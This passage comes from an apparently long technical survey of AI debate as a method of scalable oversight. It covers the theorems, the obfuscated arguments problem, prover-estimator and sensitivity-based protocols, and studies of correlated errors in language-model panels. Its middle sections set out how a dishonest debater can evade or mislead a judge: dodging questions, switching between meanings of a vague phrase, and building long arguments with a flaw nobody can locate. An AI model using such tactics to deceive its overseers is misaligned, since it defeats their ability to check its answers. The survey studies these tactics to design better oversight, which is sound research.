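Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned this saving into a theorem. They call their version of debate doubly efficient because it limits the work of the honest debater as well as that of the judge. Suppose a careful person with plenty of time could verify an answer in T steps, some of which require human judgment. The debate then runs as follows:

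1. Alice writes out all T steps and predicts the human answer wherever a step needs one.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, putting at most one question to a person.

The theorem sets these limits, where l is the length of a question put to a person:

| Who | Work required |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | Proportional to T log T |
| Judge | Proportional to l log T |
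| People answering questions | A fixed number of answers, however large T is |
| Dishonest debater | May use unlimited computing power and still loses |

The motivating example is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having experts read every draft would be far too expensive. With a debate, they would read only the few sentences the debaters dispute, however long the contract is.

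People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle's answers are partly random. In their example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice might predict that three-quarters of raters would find a certain study clearly flawed. To continue, the debaters must draw an outcome with that probability, and Alice could cheat by choosing a convenient outcome every time. To prevent this, she and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, add the two and keep only the fractional part. The result is random as long as either of them is honest. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks real raters and compares their answers with it.

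In this version, slight errors in the predicted probabilities can add up over an argument's T steps and change the conclusion. The theorem therefore also requires a number K such that the final probability never changes by more than K times the largest change in any single prediction. The number of human answers needed grows with K², so debate saves little unless K is well below the square root of T.

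Even when this number is fixed, it can be enormous. With K = 1, the published protocol checks Alice's probability to within 1/600, using about 20 million human answers for one disputed step. The computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and a practical system would surely use a rougher check. But the theorem guarantees only that the number of answers stops growing with T, so it could still be too large to collect in practice.

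The second debater is necessary because of the oracle. For problems with an exact mathematical definition, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem fails once the computation depends on an oracle, so they use competition between debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead explores single-prover methods for computations that consult an oracle.

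A further condition corresponds closely to the ceiling argument. When the debaters must find a solution as well as defend it, the time limit applies only after they have been given the solution. The theorem therefore covers confirming an answer that a debater already holds, but it does not guarantee that the debaters will find one.

The other condition is that people could have verified the answer by reading the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this could fail in practice. A model may reach an answer in a few steps using shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument that people can follow might be as long as the training data.

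Suppose the model's reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full explanation would have a million steps. The debaters could instead argue about the model's 1,000 steps and then explain only the disputed one, for a total of 2,000. But this works only if Bob can tell which of the model's steps is wrong.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read, and call this minimum the problem's *debate query complexity*.

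The method uses a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must be able to read. After reading each bit, the judge can go to one of two places depending on its value, so a judge who reads k bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places across all possible cases. If every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, the judge must be able to read about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read hardly changes this minimum.

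The main theorem combines these results to show that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class slightly extends PSPACE by also giving the judge fixed advice for each question length. The paper concludes that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but that figure is the minimum, and harder problems may need more. For example, if the judge's own procedure would take a circuit of n² gates, the method still uses only about 43 bits.

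The debaters again have unlimited computing power. The researchers leave open whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power, and whether a third debater would reduce the amount of reading.

### When both debaters hold the same false belief

A debate protocol must satisfy two requirements. *Completeness* means that a debater who follows the prescribed strategy for defending a true claim will win, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means the same for a debater who follows the prescribed strategy for refuting a false claim. When the oracle's answers are random, both requirements say only that the debater will probably win. Completeness is therefore useful only if some debater can argue for the correct answer, and soundness only if some debater can refute the wrong one.

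Suppose two teachers, Alice and Bob, debate how many primes there are from 90 to 97. The only one is 97, but both teachers also believe that 91 is prime. Alice says there are two, 91 and 97. Bob finds nothing to dispute and agrees, so the judge accepts the wrong answer.

The judge could have caught the mistake by dividing 91 by 7, which gives exactly 13, but the judge checks only what the debaters dispute, and neither disputed 91. The theorems still hold, since soundness guarantees that Bob would have won if he had challenged 91, but neither teacher knew enough to do so. Alice and Bob are both sincere, but neither is an honest debater in the theory's sense, because neither argues for the correct answer.

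The instructions to the judge don't protect against mistakes that both debaters share. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and therefore to accept whatever both debaters agree on. They argue that the judge's behaviour when this assumption is false doesn't matter, because honesty is still the best strategy. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to give debaters the right incentives, but it doesn't help a developer whose debaters have those incentives and are still mistaken.

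For questions that are too hard, Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. This could work for a blind spot the teachers are aware of, such as a date none of them ever learned. It doesn't help when the teachers wrongly believe that 91 is prime, because they are confident in their answer and so won't admit ignorance.

A developer could instead order Bob to argue that there is only one prime. Bob would know that he had to attack either 91 or 97, so a blind guess would succeed half the time. But if the debate were about all 78,498 primes up to a million, and Alice's count included one extra number, a blind guess would succeed only about one time in 78,000. Forcing Bob to disagree is therefore useful mainly when the error could be in only a few places.

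Training may gradually correct the false belief. If Bob challenges 91 by chance and the judge rewards him, he learns something neither teacher knew. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) expect debaters to improve their predictions of human judgment in this way. The new knowledge comes from the judge, who plays the same role as the lock on the suitcase.

After training, however, their procedure uses no human feedback, and Alice's answer stands unless Bob objects. If a developer used such debates to label questions for a student, the student would learn that there are two primes from 90 to 97.

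Adding a third teacher who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 would change the outcome, even though the other two would outvote it, because the judge can do the division instead of counting votes. Judged debate can therefore, in principle, recover a correct answer that only one member of a panel knows, which a majority vote cannot do. This works only if that member gets the chance to object and the objection leads to something the judge can check.

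### Which conditions a panel of teachers meets

Real teachers have limited computing power, so the PSPACE and NEXP theorems and the result on how much the judge must read do not apply to them directly. Doubly-efficient debate is closer to their situation. How well a panel meets the various conditions depends partly on whether its members are copies of one model:

| Condition | Copies of one model | Different models |
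|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | No | No |
| Debaters of similar strength | Yes | Depends on the models |
| Each debater can predict the other's answers | Mostly | Doubtful |
| People could verify the full argument | Depends on the question | Depends on the question |
| Some debater can defend the truth or refute the error | Not where the model has a firm false belief | Not where all the models share a false belief |
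| A judge from outside the panel | Only if the developer provides one | Only if the developer provides one |

The argument that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP relies on the debaters being copies, so that the honest one can predict the other's answers and plan its questions. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. They recommend using the same weights for both debaters, which ensures that they are evenly matched but also gives them the same misconceptions.

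Choosing different models makes it more likely that one of them will object to 91. But if the model that is right is also the weaker debater, it may still lose when the judge's final check is harder than a division.

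## Arguments whose flaw no debater can locate

A debater that is right and as capable as its opponent may still be unable to show the judge where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Suppose an experienced baker reads a rival shop's accounts and knows that a shop of that size cannot have sold so much bread, but she can't say which of the thousands of receipts are false. An auditor who listens only to objections about particular receipts will approve the accounts.

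In judged debate, this is called the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw neither debater can locate, though both know it exists. The debaters hold the knowledge that the conclusion is false, in the sense of the ceiling argument, but the debate gives the judge no way to confirm it.

### Trials with human debaters

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI found the problem through debates they staged in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a question well debated it in front of a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other had to defend a wrong one. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

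Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little calculation. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers avoided questions that the debaters could answer only from observation. They had tried one about slinkies (spring toys). Videos showed what the toy does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

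The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They set the target this high so that honesty would have a clear advantage, rather than only the statistical edge that many experiments look for. In their early debates, the two sides exchanged short free-form messages. This format did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. For later trials, they recruited judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

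Dishonest debaters found one tactic after another, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

| What dishonest debaters did | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Debaters state explicit claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that were misleading in combination | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
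| Switched between meanings of a vague phrase | Debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of each other |
| Repeated the same challenge so that the debate never ended | Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Built a large argument with a flaw that nobody could find | No solution |

In one of the iceberg debates, for example, a dishonest debater argued that "the iceberg" sinks lower as its air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together, and the claim is true only of the ice alone.

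None of the rule changes stopped the last tactic, the obfuscated argument. Under the rules, the judge had to assume an argument was correct if the other debater could not point to a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence was a set of worked examples, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic also seemed less useful in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters had easier ways to mislead.

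### How a debater can hide a flaw without knowing where it is

Barnes and Christiano describe a method that a dishonest debater can use without knowing where the flaw in their argument is, and it works better if they don't know. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They then argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defend each point in the same way, with a further sub-claim.

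The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. Let F be a false statement that the debater has to defend, and let A be a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. The debater makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. So exactly one of the claims is wrong, and the debaters can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

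The debater can now split each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. That gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false. Both debaters know that the argument fails, but each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true.

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used in cryptography that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and there is no known efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. The honest debater argues that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors because one of these tests shows it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

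The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. A debater who could always tell which range contained a factor could find the factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that one of its steps is wrong without saying which.

Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge eventually hears one debater call a small claim true while the other says it has a small chance of being false. The claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one, so the judge would have to check a great many claims to notice the difference.

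Barnes and Christiano do not believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. A failed search for errors would then be evidence for the proof, even though a failed search for factors would mean little.

They found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments about physics. Both kinds were long and complicated, so those traits did not give the dishonest ones away. The researchers wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. An expert might sense that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy but be unable to justify this to the judge.

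### What a few random checks can find

If nobody can point to the flaw, the judge can still check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 20. If only one step is flawed, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If a quarter of the steps are flawed, the chance that all 20 checks miss is about 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so the judge finds a flaw about 99.7% of the time.

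The difference also affects how much the judge learns when no check finds a flaw. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have no flaws or exactly one, 20 checks that find nothing should raise the judge's confidence that it has none from 50% to only 50.5%. If the alternative to no flaws were instead that a quarter of the steps are flawed, the same 20 checks would raise that confidence from 50% to 99.7%. Random checks are therefore useful for arguments whose conclusions could be wrong only if many steps were wrong.

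For other long arguments, the developer has to choose between two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts any argument that nobody can refute, the student will learn some false answers. Rejecting every argument that could hide a fatal flaw means the student will miss the true answers that no better argument supports. Two newer protocols allow the second kind of mistake and are designed to limit how often it happens.

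### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a protocol in which the sceptical debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely he thinks each part of it is. A debate has four steps:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
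2. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice chooses the sub-claim where she thinks Bob is most mistaken and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the scoring compares Bob's probability for the current claim with what his probabilities for its sub-claims imply. In the last round, it compares his probability with the person's verdict. If Bob is wrong in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses the same amount. If he is wrong in the other direction, she loses.

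Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that must all be true. Exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false, that exactly one sub-claim is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with each other. If Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1, but the tenth time she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

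0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high, and she misses the small reward that the prover receives when Bob's opening estimate supports her answer. So she can't benefit from the hidden flaw, even though Bob doesn't know where it is.

Bob can also use the same estimates against a true claim. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob insists that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim, so Alice gains little by exposing any of them. The judge can't tell from Bob's estimates whether one sub-claim is false or all ten are true.

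Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors in the sub-claims cannot overturn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls a step of an argument *ρ-stable* (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. If ten sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 10, so a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

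This version corrects a mistake in the 2025 paper, whose main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability. The corrected theorem makes two promises:

- If Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims and has a stable argument, she can earn at least a certain minimum on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of comparable computing power who keeps her average score close to what her correct answers alone would earn.

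If training reaches the equilibrium the theory describes, in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly. This guarantee applies to averages over many questions. In a single debate, the score is an imperfect guide to who was right.

The theorem also relies on a loose definition of comparable computing power. Bob's effort grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each step. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The method that constructs him uses the true answers, which the developer lacks, so in practice the developer would have to rely on training to find him.

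The only attempt covered here to train models to use the protocol was unsuccessful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one to eight billion parameters as provers and estimators on questions about long texts. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. A sample debate from a larger model included sub-claims barely related to the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and current training methods, and argue that it would not disappear with scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as likely causes, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

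Barnes raised a more basic objection in a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, arguing that prover-estimator debate does not solve the examples in which she and Christiano found the problem. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring suspicious arguments. She and Christiano wanted a way to recognise honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones, but the protocol rejects both.

### Choosing what to check by how much depends on it

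Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol that covers the same set of questions. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses immediately, or choose a sub-claim at random for the next round. At the end, a person judges the one claim that remains. Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but he doesn't need to know which of them are false.

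In their example, Alice says that most published papers on a topic are sound and support a certain claim. More precisely, she says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the true share is no more than half, she must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. These are among the two-thirds that she listed as support, so a paper drawn at random from her list is misreported with a probability of at least

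(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob can therefore expose a false claim in about one of every four draws. Li and colleagues say the argument has a sensitivity of 4.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. If even one of those papers is misreported, the number falls to 49 and she no longer has a majority. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error, and he would have to check all 50 to rule one out. Under the protocol, he can instead win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

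The general measure is called *fractional block sensitivity*. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9. If she says 50, one error is enough, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. The sensitivity equals ρ in the definition of stability.

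Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so he looks most often where an error would do the most damage. Suppose the claim about the 66 papers also depends on a single definition being correct. The definition gets a weight of 1, which raises the total weight to about 4.9. Bob then examines the definition about one time in five and any given paper about one time in 83.

His task becomes harder as the argument gets deeper, because he must pick a false sub-claim at every level. If his chance is 1/4 at each of three levels, he exposes a false answer with a probability of 1/4³, or 1 in 64. The table shows how the corresponding number grows for steps with 99 sub-claims each:

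| What each conclusion depends on | Sensitivity | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, when Alice says two-thirds are true | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| A majority, when Alice says 50 are true | 50 | 125,000 | 312,500,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims | 99 | 970,299 | 9,509,900,499 |

With three levels, the complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If every conclusion depends on all of its sub-claims, the protocol saves no work compared with checking every claim. But with a sensitivity of 4, about 190 debates are enough to expose a false answer 95% of the time.

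In theory, an Alice who gives only correct answers and keeps to stable steps never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer. That rule works only if the person who gives the final verdict is always right. If that person made random errors in 1% of verdicts, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. The developer would then have to compare how often she lost with how often a dishonest Alice would, which would take many more debates.

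The protocol does improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question rather than only on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

### Why a better protocol may not lower the cost

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. Their lower bound treats human judgment as a black box, which a checker can question but not look inside. For an argument with d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, a reliable checker must ask on the order of ρᵈ questions.

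To be right 95% of the time, for example, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. With three levels (d = 3), that is 58 questions for a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and about 873,000 for ρ = 99. This minimum holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and an honest Bob helps.

The proof starts from the questions a checker is likely to ask. When sensitivity is high, there is always some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion but that the checker will probably miss. Until the checker asks about one of these errors, the true and false cases look the same. Cleverer questioning doesn't help, because the errors could be wherever the checker is least likely to look under the new method.

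The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgment as well as the questions that people answer. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where people answer only a fixed number of questions but Bob has to go through every step himself before he can point to the wrong one. Computers can do this work instead of people, provided that Bob can predict human judgment accurately.

The bound also applies only to a given argument and assumes that its final claims all raise different questions. A teacher may know a less sensitive argument for the same answer.

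### What this means for a panel of teachers

Debate cannot practically add some of a teacher's correct answers to the training signal, because every argument for them that a person could follow is long and fragile. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without ever seeing a translated text. The model may translate a sentence correctly but have no short, stable argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language.

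Checking 970,299 claims may be worthwhile for one important decision, especially if models do most of the checking, but a training set of 100,000 questions would require about 97 billion checks. A developer could instead accept the teacher's answer without an argument, but then the debate would no longer protect the student from the teacher's mistakes.

The number of true answers lost this way depends on how often teachers can find stable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving leave as an open question. Arguments are more stable when many separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, as in the example of the published papers. Mathematical proofs are usually among the least stable, because one bad step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a formal proof checker for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

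Using different models as teachers can give a panel more knowledge, but it can also make it harder for one member to check another. In a reply to a reader, Irving explained that prover-estimator debate assumes that Alice and Bob have similar abilities and ways of thinking. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that she can work through but Bob can't answer.

In an obfuscated argument, Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so letting him express doubt without locating the flaw can keep a false answer out of the training signal. This doesn't help with a shared blind spot, because Bob has no doubt to express. If both teachers believe that 91 is prime, Bob will say that it is almost certainly prime when asked for a probability, and Alice will see no reason to correct him.

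Random checks can help here, because Li and colleagues have Bob choose sub-claims at random, whether or not he believes them. Suppose Alice says which of the eight numbers from 90 to 97 are prime and concludes that there are two. A mistake about any one of them would change the total, so the sensitivity is 8 and Bob chooses 91 one time in eight. The judge then divides it by 7 and discovers the mistake. The probability of this happening at least once in 20 debates is 93%, even if neither debater suspects a mistake. The judge must be able to test the sub-claim and must not share the teachers' misconception.

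Long, fragile arguments would need more than random checks. Under the lower bound, a protocol could still do better if human judgment has a structure it can use. *How to Avoid Debate* considers an extreme case, in which the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple formula such as the equation of a straight line. Two different lines cross at most once, so anyone who changes one answer but keeps all the answers on a line must change almost all the others too. One randomly chosen question would then almost certainly expose the change. For answers with this structure, the paper's protocol needs only one question to the oracle, provided that the prover has limited computing power.

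Nobody has shown that human judgment follows such a formula. The paper presents the result as a first step towards judgments that a simple machine learning model could learn to predict. Its other results cover computations that still give the right output when a small share of the answers are wrong, and such computations already have low sensitivity. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that the classical methods could be adapted to human judgment, because a protocol would essentially have to read the code behind that judgment. They leave open whether a weaker kind of structure would be enough.

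Barnes suggests looking instead at what the debaters understand. In the RSA-2048 example, a debater with the right mathematical concepts can quickly tell whether a lemma in the proof is correct, but not which range contains a factor. If a protocol could show the judge that the debaters would have recognised a false step, the judge could trust a long and fragile argument in which they found none. Barnes hopes future work will find such a protocol. It would still leave out anything a model knows but cannot support with an argument people understand.

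## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes

Debate offers little protection against a false belief that every debater shares. Researchers can estimate how common such beliefs are by asking several models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. The models in the studies below answered alone, so these measurements don't include the effect of discussion, which can make models' errors more alike.

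### Three figures that describe a panel

A developer can begin to assess a panel by measuring the accuracy of its best member and of its majority vote, along with its coverage. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions.

| | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 276 | 90.5% |
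| Majority vote of all 15 | 257 | 84.3% |
| Coverage | 300 | 98.4% |

The best model missed 24 questions that at least one other model answered correctly. This gap between the best model's score and the panel's coverage is the most a developer could gain by choosing among the panel's answers instead of always using the best model's.

The vote got 19 fewer questions right than the best model, so it must have overruled at least 19 of that model's correct answers. By contrast, a vote can beat every member when the members make mistakes on different questions.

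The widest gap is between the vote and coverage, at 43 questions. On each of these, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote produced a different answer. Discussion, or a better way of combining answers, could in principle recover the correct ones. All 15 models got the remaining five questions wrong, so those are candidates for shared blind spots.

The majority vote did badly because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no method of combining the answers can recover the group's knowledge without access to the correct answers. Their evidence does not establish this, because they report results only for a majority vote.

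Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that coverage limits every procedure that outputs one of the members' answers, but not procedures that build a new answer, such as the sum of the three cards.

Getting close to the limit is difficult. Chen tried several routers, programs that predict which model will answer a question correctly and send the question to that model. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and coverage was 96.7%. One router closed about 9% of the gap, which could be due to chance, and three others closed none of it. One of those three, the language model GPT-5-mini, sent every question to the same model. According to Chen, the routers did poorly because the wording of a question gives little indication of which model will get it right.

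### Why a vote needs independent errors

The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, each is right more than half the time, and they make mistakes independently, then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 90.1% with nine and about 98% with 25.

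The theorem applies only if voters err independently. If each voter is right 70% of the time and they all err on the same questions, a majority vote of a thousand of them is also right only 70% of the time.

Real panels fall between these extremes. To find out where, researchers record a 1 for each question a model gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right, and then calculate the correlation between two models' records. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. For k models with an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

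k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k. A correlation of r between the errors multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (k − 1)r, so the panel's average varies as much as that of a smaller, "effective" number of independent voters. This effective number falls from k when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1. For any r above 0, it cannot exceed 1/r, however many models the panel has.

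### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

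9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

At that correlation, no number of extra judges would bring the panel above 2.6 votes.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Kohli simulated votes in which each judge kept its own pattern of mistakes on easy, medium and hard pairs but erred independently of the others. The simulated panel was right on about 94%. Differences in difficulty, grouped this way, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

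All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02%.

Three further tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Best judge | Majority vote | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
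| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the better explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better response | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. On the main set, weighting each judge by its accuracy gave 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of mistakes from the votes alone, gave 70.7%. Weights based on the correlations between judges gave 72.4%, but did worse than a plain vote on the task about explanations. The accuracy and correlation weights also relied on known correct answers, which a developer labelling new data would not have.

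All the judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. At least one was right on the other 949, so the panel's coverage was 94.9%. The vote was right on 720 of those 949 pairs and wrong on 229, even though at least one judge had given the correct label. The 94% from the simulation is an estimate of a vote's accuracy, so its closeness to the 94.9% coverage is a coincidence.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than across them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge made the vote more accurate.

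### How lucky guesses inflate coverage

Coverage counts lucky guesses, so the nine judges' 94.9% is less impressive than it looks. Nine judges guessing at random among the three labels would have covered 1 − (2/3)⁹ = 97.4% of the pairs. Similarly, 15 random guessers would cover 98.7% of four-option questions, slightly more than the 98.4% in the Colombian study.

High coverage on multiple-choice questions is therefore very weak evidence of knowledge. The real models were far more accurate than guessers but had lower coverage because they tended to choose the same wrong option, while the guesses were spread across the options.

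Removing the options removes most of the luck. Chen put the same 79 graduate-level science questions to a group of models in both formats. With options, at least one model was right on every question. Without them, every model was wrong on ten, so coverage fell to 87.3%, while the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Chen also measured coverage on two other tasks without options:

| Task | Best model | Coverage | All models wrong |
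|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 67 models | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Programming, 18 models | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Science without options | 77% | 87.3% | 10 of 79 |

These are better estimates of what a panel can answer, and they leave a gap of about ten points between the best model and coverage. The estimates are rough because there are few shared failures. For mathematics, the 95% interval for the share of questions that every model misses runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors can also count correct answers as failures. An early version of Chen's grading program understated one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

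### What correlations between pairs leave out

A developer who knows only how accurate the models are and how strongly each pair's errors correlate cannot work out the panel's coverage. Suppose three models are each right half the time, and their errors follow one of these patterns:

| Pattern of errors | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Each model errs independently | 50% | 87.5% |
| Either none or exactly two are wrong | 25% | 100% |
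| Either exactly one or all three are wrong | 75% | 75% |

In each of the last two patterns, the four possible combinations of right and wrong models are equally likely. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in all three patterns, so the effective number of votes is 3 in each. Coverage still ranges from 75% to 100%, and the pattern with the highest coverage has the least accurate vote.

Chen proves that this ambiguity exists for any panel of three or more, and it also appeared in the measurements. A standard statistical model, fitted to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 models, predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, but they did so on 5.2%. The gap grew with the size of the panel, which suggests that there are a few problems that nearly every model fails for a common reason.

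Adding models cannot remove errors that come from a shared source. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, treat each yes-or-no question as having a difficulty that affects all models, plus some luck specific to each. If every model has an error rate of ε, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the strength of the shared part. This ρ describes the underlying difficulty, so it is not the same number as r. With ε = 20% and ρ = 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured for 12 models on medical questions, an unlimited panel would still be wrong about 13% of the time, even with the best possible rule for combining answers.

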